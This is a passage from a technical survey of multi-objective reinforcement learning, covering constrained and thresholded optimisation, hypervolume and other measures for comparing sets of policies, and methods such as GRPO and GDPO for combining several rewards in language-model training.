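If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.01, the robot takes route A, whose safety score is 0, and λ rises by 0.04 per round. After 25 rounds λ reaches 1, where A and C tie with a score of 6. Above 1 the robot takes C, whose safety score is 10, and λ falls by 0.06. From then on λ hovers around 1, and the robot takes A about 60% of the time and C about 40%. The mixture averages (6, 4), which meets the constraint exactly and is the best the robot can do.

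This works in general for finite problems with discounting, if randomised policies are acceptable and at least one policy meets the constraint. Each λ has a best Lagrangian score, and the lowest of these scores then equals the best return of any policy that meets the constraint. In the example both are 6. They are equal because the attainable values form a convex set. Lu and colleagues note that this convexity also follows from older work on constrained Markov decision processes. If the program solves each scalar problem exactly, then with small enough steps and enough rounds, a mixture of the policies from all rounds gets as close to the optimum as the designer wants.

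Several things that an owner might expect do not follow:

- The final policy may break the constraint. At every stage the robot takes either A or C, and only the mixture has the right average.
- Individual runs may break it too. Four runs in ten have a safety score of 10, and the other six have a score of 0.
- Training may break it for a long time, as in the first 25 rounds here.
- The best deterministic policy may be out of reach. Among single routes, B is the most punctual that meets the constraint, but at λ = 1 it scores 4 against 6 for A and C, and no other λ selects it either.
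- Neural networks don't solve each scalar problem exactly, so the proof does not cover them.

A constraint that can never be broken may also be too strict. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that has promised customers a fixed amount of ore but could gamble on exploration instead. Its managers might break the promise if the possible gain were large enough, but they cannot easily put a figure on the damage to the company's reputation. Vamplew and colleagues suggest training policies for a range of figures and letting the managers choose after seeing the results.

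### Thresholded lexicographic learning

Another way to use a minimum level is to rank options by safety up to that level and then by punctuality. With a threshold of 4, the program treats any safety score above 4 as 4. The capped scores are 0 for A, 3 for D, and 4 for B and C. Punctuality breaks the tie, so B wins. This rule therefore picks the route that no weighted sum or Lagrange multiplier can. (Without the cap, this would be the ordinary lexicographic order, and C would win.)

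The rule always works for a single choice from a finite set of options with known values. It returns the most punctual option that meets the threshold, or the safest option if none does. Vamplew and colleagues mention such thresholds as a way to build satisficing agents, which turn to other objectives once they have achieved enough of one.

The rule can fail when a task has several steps and involves chance. Suppose the robot has an equal chance of starting on a quiet street, where its only route scores (0, 8), or on a busy one, where it can choose between (10, 0) and (2, 4). The owner wants safety to average at least 4. Taking (10, 0) on the busy street gives an average of (5, 4), which meets the threshold. But a program that applies the threshold separately in each state rules out that route because its safety score is 0, and takes (2, 4) instead. The average is then (1, 6), so the robot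 loses four points of punctuality to gain more safety than the owner required.

Adding past rewards to the state does not solve this, because the robot has not received any when it chooses. It would need to account for what happens on the quiet street, even though it is not on that street. If the owner instead wanted each run to reach the threshold, (2, 4) would be the right choice.

Thresholds also make learning unstable. If noise lowers the estimate of B's safety from 4 to 3.99, C overtakes B, and the chosen route's punctuality drops from 4 to 0. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) reports this kind of instability in a form of Q-learning that adds accumulated expected rewards to the state. On a small test problem called Space Traders, with a threshold on one objective, the policy the agent judged best changed often during training.

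The jump at the threshold also rules out the approximation guarantee of Peng and colleagues, which needs a score that changes smoothly. Rounding a safety total of 4 down to 3.99 would turn a success into a failure.

If outcomes are deterministic and the number of steps is fixed, a planner can avoid these problems by storing past rewards exactly and comparing final totals. It finds the best final total reachable from each action, without averaging, and chooses the action whose total ranks highest. This works for thresholds and for any other complete and transitive order, whether or not a single number can represent it.

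## Comparing policies without a single score

If the delivery robot's owner has chosen a formula for combining the objectives, a single number is enough to evaluate a route. Many designers instead train a set of policies and let users choose among them, so they have to judge the training before anyone has decided how much each objective matters.

With a scalar reward, engineers plot the average return against training time. The plot shows when the policy improves, which of two algorithms ends with the higher return, and when the curve has been flat long enough to stop training. Vector rewards don't directly allow these comparisons. Suppose training moves the robot from route B (4, 4) to route A (10, 0), where the first number is punctuality and the second is safety. The punctuality curve rises and the safety curve falls, so the plot doesn't show whether the robot has improved overall. Similarly,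 if one algorithm finds routes A and C (0, 10) and another finds only B, the vectors alone don't determine which algorithm is better.

Engineers can't always train until no new undominated policies appear, because that may never happen. In the stay-or-leave example, the Pareto front is infinite, so there is always another undominated policy to find. A method that bounds how good any undiscovered policy could be, like that of Röpke and colleagues, gives engineers another way to decide when to stop.

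Engineers can still reject a dominated policy without knowing the owner's priorities. For example, Route D (3, 3) is worse than B under any formula that increases with both objectives.

This test can rank fewer pairs of options as the number of objectives grows. If two options have independent random scores, each added objective halves the chance that one dominates the other. With sixteen objectives, the chance is one in 32,768. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues note in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) that positive correlation between objectives raises this chance and negative correlation lowers it. On their random test problems with 1,024 possible solutions each, fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven and more than 99% with twenty.

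### Dominance between sets

An algorithm that returns several policies needs a comparison between sets. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, define several, for sets from which the dominated vectors have already gone:

- S weakly dominates T if, for every vector in T, S contains one that is at least as good on every objective.
- S is better than T if S weakly dominates T and the sets are not identical.
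- S dominates T if, for every vector in T, S contains one that dominates it.
- S and T are incomparable if neither weakly dominates the other.

For example, {A, B, C} is better than {A, C} because it contains the same routes plus B. It doesn't dominate {A, C}, since no route dominates A or C. {B} dominates {D}. {A, C} and {B} are incomparable because neither A nor C scores at least 4 on both objectives, and B doesn't reach 10 on either.

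These definitions allow a limited kind of learning curve, because a program that keeps every undominated policy it has found has a collection that can only stay the same or get better. This would also be true of a program that tried policies at random, so improvement in the collection is not evidence that the algorithm is learning.

### Hypervolume

Researchers usually want a number as well, and the most common one is hypervolume. To compute it, they pick a reference point worse than any result they care about. Each vector and the reference point form opposite corners of a box. The hypervolume of a set of vectors is the total volume that their boxes cover, counting overlaps once.

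| Reference point | {A, C} | {B} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 |
| (−5, −5) | 125 | 81 |

Measured from (0, 0), A's rectangle is 10 by 0 and C's is 0 by 10, so neither has any area. B's is 4 by 4. Measured from (−5, −5), A's rectangle is 15 by 5 and C's is 5 by 15. Each has an area of 75, and their overlap has an area of 25, so together they cover 125. B's rectangle is 9 by 9, with an area of 81.

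The ranking reverses even though the routes haven't changed. The two sets tie when the reference point is about (−1.33, −1.33), and moving it further down favours the extreme routes. Since {A, C} and {B} are incomparable, neither ranking is a mistake, but whoever picks the reference point decides which set ranks higher.

If S is better than T, and every vector in both sets beats the reference point on every objective, then S has the larger hypervolume. So when one set has a larger hypervolume, the other can't be better, though the two may be incomparable. If some vectors don't beat the reference point on every objective, a better set can tie with a worse one. For example, {B} and {A, B, C} both have a hypervolume of 16 when measured from (0, 0), although {A, B, C} is better.

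Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, attribute much of the measure's popularity to this guarantee, which at the time only scores based on hypervolume had. Emmerich (2026), in *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets*, proves it for another score, called magnitude. With two objectives and a reference point of (0, 0), the magnitude of a set is

1 + (highest score on objective 1 + highest score on objective 2)/2 + hypervolume/4

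This gives 11 for {A, C}, 9 for {B} and 15 for {A, B, C}. Magnitude correctly ranks {A, B, C} above {B}. It also ranks {A, C} above {B}, while hypervolume with the same reference point ranks {B} above {A, C}. Two scores can therefore both be consistent with dominance and still rank incomparable sets differently.

### Expected utility and sparsity

Expected utility uses an assumed distribution of users instead of a reference point. For each choice of weights, it takes the highest weighted sum in the set, then averages these sums over the weights. If the weight on punctuality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, {A, C} scores 7.5 and {B} scores 4. *PRISM* (2026) reports expected utility alongside hypervolume because hypervolume has no direct link to what a user gains.

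The result depends on the assumed users. Adding B to {A, C} leaves the score at 7.5, because B is not the best route for any weights. But for an owner who judges a route by the smaller of its two returns, {B} scores 4 and {A, C} scores 0.

Taking the highest weighted sum also assumes that each user gets the best policy in the set. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) object that an agent given the weights as input may not respond to them properly. Suppose the robot ignores the weights and tosses a coin between A and C. Over many episodes, researchers would observe both routes and credit the robot with the hypervolume and expected utility of {A, C}. But a user would get an average weighted score of only 5, whatever weights they entered.

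*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead averages the score the agent actually achieves for each choice of weights, which would give 5 here. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return on it, which would be close to zero for the coin-tossing robot. This correlation does not measure quality by itself, however. A robot that always picked the better of A and C would switch routes only once as the weight rose, and the resulting ties would make its Spearman correlation about 0.87 rather than 1.

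Sparsity measures the gaps between policies. Park and Sung sort the policies' scores on each objective, square the differences between neighbouring scores, add up the squares over all objectives and divide by one less than the number of policies. Lower sparsity is supposed to be better because it gives users a finer choice. {A, C} has a sparsity of 200, and {A, B, C} has a sparsity of 52.

Unlike hypervolume, sparsity can get worse when a set improves. A set containing B and a new route at (5, 3) has a sparsity of 2. Adding A improves the set but raises its sparsity to 18. *LEMUR* (2026) warns against reading sparsity without hypervolume, because a front that has collapsed to almost nothing can have an excellent sparsity score. Sparsity is also undefined for a single policy, because the formula divides by zero.

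The definition also varies. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the average straight-line distance between neighbours, which is 14.1 for {A, C} and 7.2 for {A, B, C}.

### What a list of scores cannot establish

Since every score has gaps, reporting several seems an obvious remedy. Zitzler and colleagues proved that it cannot work in general. Suppose there are at least two objectives and each can take any real value. Then no finite list of single-set scores, combined with any rule for comparing the lists, correctly determines for every pair of sets whether one is better than the other. The idea of the proof fits the robot's two objectives:

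1. Consider all the vectors (x, 10 − x) with x between 0 and 10. None of them dominates another, so any collection of them is a possible result.
2. There are more such collections than there are real numbers, but only as many lists of k real numbers as there are real numbers. So two different collections, S and T, must have identical scores on all k measures. This is still true if we consider only collections with at least two vectors.
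3. Because S and T differ, one of them contains a vector z that the other lacks. Say it is S. Then S is better than {z}, because it contains z and at least one more vector. T is not better than {z}, because no other vector on the line is at least as good as z.
4. S and T have the same scores, so any rule gives the same answer when it compares each of them with {z}. One of those answers is wrong.

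The second step relies on infinite collections, which no program returns. Zitzler and colleagues show that if the sets have a maximum size, one number per set is enough to check for dominance. The number can interleave the digits of every entry, so that (0.12, 0.34) becomes 0.1324, and a program can decode the numbers to compare the sets. (Encoding the size as well would cover all finite sets.) However, such a number only stores the set, so a higher value doesn't mean a better set.

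Their second theorem is more relevant in practice. Suppose S weakly dominates T exactly when S is at least as high as T on every score. Then there must be at least as many scores as objectives, even if each set contains only one vector. For example, neither A nor C weakly dominates the other on the two objectives, but a single score would rank one at least as high as the other and so wrongly imply that it does. An engineer with sixteen objectives would need at least sixteen scores, which is no simpler than looking at the vectors.

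Scores for pairs of sets don't have this limitation. Zitzler and colleagues recommend the epsilon indicator. Its additive version is the smallest amount that S would need to gain on every objective to weakly dominate T. {A, C} would need 4 to weakly dominate {B}, and {B} would need 6 to weakly dominate {A, C}. Both numbers are positive, so the sets are incomparable. {B} scores −1 against {D}, meaning that it could lose 1 on every objective and still weakly dominate {D}. {D} would need to gain 1 to weakly dominate {B}, so {B} is better. The drawback is that comparing six algorithms requires 30 pairwise scores instead of six single ones, and there still may not be a winner.

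### The cost of computing hypervolume

With two objectives, a program can sort the vectors and add up rectangular strips, which takes time roughly proportional to n log n for n vectors. With more objectives, it can cut the volume into slices and treat each slice as a problem with one fewer objective. Guerreiro and colleagues note that each extra objective typically multiplies the running time of such methods by up to n.

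Faster methods exist, at least in theory. *A Box Decomposition Algorithm to Compute the Hypervolume Indicator* (2015) describes an algorithm by Timothy Chan whose worst-case time for n vectors and p objectives grows roughly as n^(p/3) when p is at least 4, but it reports no known implementation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 100 vectors would take about 460 operations with four objectives, 4.6 million with ten and 46 billion with sixteen.

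Exact algorithms probably can't avoid this growth. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) cites a proof that the time must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of objectives, unless P equals NP. Researchers can instead estimate the volume by random sampling. According to *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (2024), an earlier sampling method takes time proportional to n/ε² for a relative error of ε, so halving the error takes four times as long. For a fixed number of objectives, the paper gives a method that is faster only when the required error is very small.

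### Current practice

*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity as the three standard measures. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) plots hypervolume and sparsity during the training of a simulated walking robot, which makes a kind of learning curve possible again. So researchers who avoid combining their objectives in training often still use a single number to evaluate the result.

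Researchers sometimes use reference points chosen by others. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) took its reference points from a GitHub discussion, and *LEMUR* used the ones supplied with its benchmark. A shared reference point makes algorithms comparable on the same task, but according to *LEMUR*, hypervolumes from different tasks are not comparable because they also depend on the scale of the rewards.

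*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark of resource-allocation problems, has a better standard for its simpler tasks. A program can try every possible allocation and compute the highest achievable hypervolume, so researchers can see how far an algorithm falls short of it. On larger tasks this takes too long, so they can only compare algorithms with each other.

Park and Sung found in 2025 that most benchmarks had only two to four objectives, so it is unclear whether the algorithms work with more. De las Heras Molins and colleagues add that slow software often limits tests to a few simple environments and short training runs.

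Park and Sung tested their method on a problem with sixteen objectives, in which an agent controls the traffic lights at a junction of four roads. Each road has four incoming lanes, and the waiting time in each lane is a separate objective. The method compresses the sixteen rewards into four weighted averages and runs envelope Q-learning on those. A second network is trained to reconstruct the original rewards from the averages, and training also adjusts the averages' weights to make this easier.

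All the weights in the four averages are positive, so a policy that is optimal for some weighting of those averages is also Pareto optimal on the original sixteen objectives. Any policy that dominated it on the sixteen would do better on all four averages. When Park and Sung removed the requirement that weights be positive, the hypervolume fell to zero.

The comparison with envelope Q-learning used all sixteen rewards. Waiting times cannot be negative, so no lane's return can exceed zero. The table gives each hypervolume as a share of the box between the reference point and the point where every lane's return is zero.

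| Reference value in every lane | Sixteen rewards | Four averages | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10,000 | 0.44% | 16.7% | 38 |
| −20,000 | 7.6% | 45% | 5.9 |
| −40,000 | 37% | 68% | 1.8 |

The compressed version does better in every row, but the size of its lead depends mostly on the reference point. A sixteen-dimensional volume is a product of sixteen lengths, so a box 26% longer on every side has about 38 times the volume. In a lunar-landing task with five objectives, the lead was 8.3-fold with one reference point and 4.9-fold with a more distant one.

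The advantage on the traffic problem is smaller when measured by expected utility. The compressed version averaged −2,000 ± 1,000, and the original averaged −3,400 ± 2,900. Park and Sung trained each method eight times and dropped the runs with the highest and lowest hypervolume, so each average covers six runs. The evidence that compression helps is therefore fairly good, but summarizing it as "38 times better" would be misleading.

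## How language-model training combines several rewards

A language model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is a policy whose actions are tokens. After training it to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. They may want answers to be correct, in the right format, short enough and pleasant to read. They score each answer on these qualities and usually combine the scores into one number.

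### How a reward model scores an answer

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or count its tokens. For qualities that no program can check, such as good writing, developers use a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. They train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In the usual design, if two answers get scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

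1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

and training minimises the cross-entropy of these predictions. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, predict a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer.

A person comparing two answers may weigh accuracy against tone, which combines those objectives before anyone writes a formula. The reward model's scores also rank all the answers to a question, even if majority preferences among them form a cycle.

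*LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains a model to write very long texts, uses a reward model of this kind alongside rewards for length and format. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based only on rules, partly because a language model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a neural reward model.

### From a group of answers to an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used way to train on such scores. For each question:

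1. The model writes a group of answers, for example 4 or 16.
2. The program computes a reward for each answer.
3. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the advantage of the answer that contains the token, and averages the results to get the update.

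Suppose one of four answers earns 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1.5 for the successful answer and −0.5 for each of the others. If all four earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the question would have no effect. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. Some implementations divide by the number of answers, which only rescales the advantages.)

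GRPO is a version of the policy-gradient estimator that uses the mean reward of a group of answers as the baseline and limits how far one update can change a token's probability. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate values. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO saves memory by comparing answers within a group instead.

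GRPO learns no value function and takes no maximum over actions, so the Bellman argument for a scalar reward does not apply to it. The argument hardly applies to PPO either, because the Bellman equation for a fixed policy holds separately for each entry of a reward vector. The scalar becomes necessary at step 4, where a single backward pass needs one coefficient for each log-probability. An answer with four rewards has four possible coefficients, so the developer has to combine them or run several backward passes.

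### How developers combine rewards

The simplest way to combine rewards is to add them. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) adds 0.1 to the reward if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language, and applies a penalty as an answer approaches the maximum length. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its rewards for factual accuracy with a preference score from an existing reward model, a penalty of 1 for bad formatting and a length penalty that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

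Other developers let one failure override everything else. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, a correct answer can run to 25,600 tokens without a length penalty, but an answer that doesn't end properly gets −0.5 in place of its accuracy score, and one with a faulty reasoning section gets −1, even if the answer is right. *FEVO* (2025), which describes a model for finance, gives −2 for a bad format, −1.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 2 when both are right. *LANG* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the language, format and answer are all right, and 0 otherwise.

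The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to transcribe documents using a reward that combines 34 weighted scores and penalties. A "length gate" multiplies seven of the scores, reducing or removing their credit if the output is much too long or too short. The developers subtract a further penalty for long outputs but not for short ones, because penalizing short outputs could make an empty page score higher than half a page of correct text.

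In language-model training, the program scores only finished answers, so it can use formulas like these without the problems they cause for Bellman updates. It applies the formula to each answer before averaging, which rewards answers that combine the desired qualities. For example, if half of a model's answers are correct but badly formatted and the other half are wrong but well formatted, its average reward is zero under a rule like *LANG*'s.

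### Two rewards and two answers

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) examines what happens when GRPO receives a sum of rewards. In its example, two answers are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. The two totals can combine in six ways if order doesn't matter, but GRPO produces only two patterns of advantages from them.

The paper's alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and adds the results. It then normalises the sums across the whole batch of questions, which doesn't change the number of patterns. The table also includes a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

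| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0, 1 and 1, 2 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1, 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |

Liu and colleagues argue that an answer that beats another on both rewards should get a stronger update than one that beats it on only one. GRPO gives both the same update because it divides by the standard deviation, which is twice as large when the totals are 0 and 2 as when they are 0 and 1. Leaving out the division restores the difference, but with more answers or more rewards, GDPO produces many more distinct update patterns than this fix does.

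Adding rewards loses the information about which reward each answer earned. Answers scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) both total 1, and the difference between them can't be recovered from the totals. GDPO, which computes advantages for each reward separately and then adds them, doesn't solve this when the rewards have equal weights. The first reward gives the two answers advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, the second gives them −0.71 and 0.71, and each answer's sum is zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three answers scoring (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but by their own formula the separate advantages are non-zero and cancel when added.

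In a more varied group, GDPO can break the tie. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, shows that equal totals do not generally lead to equal advantages when each reward is normalised separately. Take four answers:

| Scores | GRPO | GDPO before the batch step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| (0, 0) | −1.5 | −1.37 |

GDPO favours the first answer because only one answer in the group earned the first reward, while two earned the second. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation is equivalent to multiplying it by a weight, here 2 for the first reward and 1.73 for the second. GDPO therefore still uses a weighted sum, but the weights change from question to question and depend on how much each reward varies across the answers rather than on which reward matters more.

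### Tests of GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and one for the right format. They then trained three models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The tool-calling results are averages over five training runs. The results on AIME, a mathematics competition, are averages over 16 answers to each problem.

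| Model and measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool-calling accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME answers too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
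| Qwen3 4B, AIME accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Training with either GDPO or GRPO made all three models less accurate on AIME, but GDPO reduced accuracy less while making answers much shorter. AIME accuracy was higher with GDPO than with GRPO by 6.3 percentage points for the smallest DeepSeek model and 2.3 points for Qwen3. On easier mathematics tests, the two methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

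The version of GRPO without division did badly on tool calling. With the 1.5B model, its accuracy was 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO's, but none of its outputs had the right format. Having a larger number of distinct advantage patterns therefore doesn't guarantee better training.

Liu and colleagues trained the 7B DeepSeek model on programming problems, with rewards for passing tests, staying short and running without errors. The models trained with GRPO and GDPO passed about the same share of tests on all four benchmarks, but the GDPO model produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers. On CodeContests, for example, both passed 65.6% of tests, but 3.9% of the GRPO model's programs had errors, compared with 2.5% of the GDPO model's.

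Other groups have had mixed results. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, trained a 4B Qwen3 model for accuracy and length, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after GRPO on a plain sum and only 13.4% after GDPO. A version that normalised rewards separately but left out GDPO's final batch step reached 38.8%, so the failure probably came from that step or its settings. (Liu and colleagues had found that the same step made training more stable.)

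In tool-calling tests in *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), GDPO scored 1.3 points higher than GRPO with a 1.5B model and 0.7 points lower with a 3B model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that none of four GDPO-style runs beat a single-reward baseline, although one ran out of memory. Separate normalisation can help, but these results don't support using it by default.

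### Why weights can fail to set priorities

Both methods let a developer give correctness more weight than length, but the reward that is easier to earn may still dominate. In the mathematics experiments, models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell.

Suppose two answers to a hard question are both wrong and only one is short enough. If the length reward has weight w, the totals are w and 0. GRPO then gives the answers advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 for any positive w, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. GDPO applies the weight after normalising, so a small w weakens the update, but the accuracy reward still has no effect because both answers are wrong.

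For the 7B DeepSeek model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on the correctness reward at 1 and reduced the weight on the length reward. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

A conditional reward, which gives credit for a short answer only if it is also correct, worked better. A short correct answer then scores 2, a long correct one scores 1, and a wrong one scores 0. When both answers to a hard question are wrong, both score 0, so the model isn't trained to prefer shorter wrong answers. The conditional reward also ranks a long correct answer above a short wrong one, whereas each would score 1 under the plain sum.

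| AIME results, 7B model | Accuracy | Answers too long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO with the conditional reward dominates both the original model and GRPO with the same reward, but not GDPO with the plain reward, which produced far fewer overlong answers. The weight on length also became more useful, because lowering it now steadily increased the share of long answers.

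*What Broke & Why* likewise recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. But if every reward depends on complete success, a model that rarely succeeds gets almost no guidance. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, avoid this on programming tasks by rewarding each stage. A program earns 0.05 for valid syntax, another 0.05 if it compiles, 0.25 if it runs and 0.60 if it passes every test. Only programs that pass every test can earn the speed reward of up to 0.20.

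### What later methods change before the sum

Several methods from 2026 keep the final sum but change what goes into it.

DVAO, Jiang and colleagues' method, gives a reward more weight when it varies more within the group. It multiplies each normalised reward by that reward's standard deviation, which cancels GDPO's division by the same quantity. The results add up to the same centred total that GRPO uses, but DVAO divides it by the sum of the rewards' separate standard deviations, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the total.

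For the two-answer example, DVAO gives the same two patterns as GRPO, but it differs when rewards conflict. If two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 0.9), their totals are nearly equal, but GRPO still gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, while DVAO gives them about 0.04 and −0.04. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy with the 4B model, compared with 39.0% for GRPO on a plain sum, even though DVAO doesn't distinguish a total of 1 from a total of 2 in the simplest case.

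CorrGRPO also keeps the centred total but bases the divisor on the correlations between rewards. Its average score on four programming benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's, depending on model size.

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes answers whose advantages on different rewards disagree. The strict version drops any answer with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. In the four-answer table, it would drop the three partly successful answers and learn only from the one that scored (0, 0). A milder version drops an answer only if its advantages largely cancel. Both versions also weaken the update for questions that lose many answers.

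In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce the weight of rewards that the model already earns most of the time. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^g, where s is the average reward as a share of its possible range and g sets the strength of the effect. With g = 0.75, a correctness reward at 40% of its maximum counts about 6.4 times as much as a length reward at 95%.

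Wang and colleagues compared these methods on a 7B DeepSeek model, with rewards for correctness and length. The comparison included SAW, which weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean. They report accuracy as the average over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
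| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

The two most accurate methods also produced answers over 50% longer than those of GDPO, GD²PO and DVAO, so part of their lead may come from enforcing the length reward less strictly. SA-MRPO and SAW can be compared more fairly because their answers are almost equal in length, but the 2.5-point gap between them is not much larger than the variation between training runs, about 2 points for each method. DVAO did worse than GDPO here, although its developers found the opposite, and no method is reliably best across these studies.

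### Keeping the objectives apart

Jiang and colleagues show that, apart from the limit on update size, a weighted sum of separate advantages gives the same update as a sum of separate gradients with the same weights. Computing the gradients separately therefore helps only if they are combined in some other way, such as with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA).

Some researchers train language models by computing a separate gradient for each objective and combining the gradients into one update direction. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) applies a variant of the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) to direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The method uses rescaled gradients to choose the weights but applies those weights to the original gradients. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) starts from the user's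 weighted sum and adjusts the direction to help whichever objective would improve least.

Gradient-based weighting requires extra passes through a large model, which He and colleagues consider too much computation for this kind of training. In their tests, it raised GRPO's tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.4% with the 1.5B model but lowered it from 36.3% to 35.6% with the 3B model. SAW needs no extra passes and reached 33.5% with the 1.5B model and 36.4% with the 3B model.

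*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate policy for each reward, each with its own loss. The policies share one network, and a learned prefix tells it which policy to follow. An additional policy, with its own prefix, learns typical failures. To generate each token, the program runs all the policies, takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' scores for each possible token, and subtracts the failure policy's scores. Users can change these weights after training. With two rewards, each token takes about three times as much computation. The separate losses still update the shared network.

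On science questions with rewards for accuracy and format, this method beat the best alternative by 17.8 points with a 1.5B DeepSeek model, mostly through better formatting. With a 3B Qwen model, the lead was only 0.6 points. Liang and colleagues also report a lead of 8.0 points with a 1.5B Qwen model, but averaging the individual scores in their table, as they do for the other methods, gives a lead of 2.6 points.

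*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) avoids summing rewards when each concerns a different part of the answer. In the paper, models solve a mathematics problem and then state how confident they are. Tokens in the solution get an advantage based on correctness, and tokens in the confidence statement get one based on how well the stated confidence matches the result. Each token still has a single coefficient, so one backward pass is enough. The method performed about as well as a carefully designed combined reward, but it can't separate correctness from length because both depend on the same tokens.

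## Whether the engineering case shows that goals are scalar

Almost every training method described so far arrives at a single number somewhere, even when it starts from a vector of rewards. That invites an argument about goals themselves:

1. Learning algorithms need a scalar wherever they choose between options.
2. A system can learn a goal only through such an algorithm.
3. So every goal that a system can learn is the maximisation of a scalar.

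"Scalar" can refer to three things in this argument. The delivery robot may compare numbers when it chooses a route. Its designer may set a scalar reward before training, which is a fixed rule that gives each step one number. Or the owner's goal may be scalar, meaning that some such reward would rank all policies exactly as the owner does. Premise 1 is about the moment of choice, but the conclusion is about the goal.

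Premise 1 also needs qualification. Argmax needs a complete order without cycles, which need not come from a single number. One backward pass differentiates a single number, but methods such as UPGrad change how that number is defined at every step.

### The case for a scalar reward

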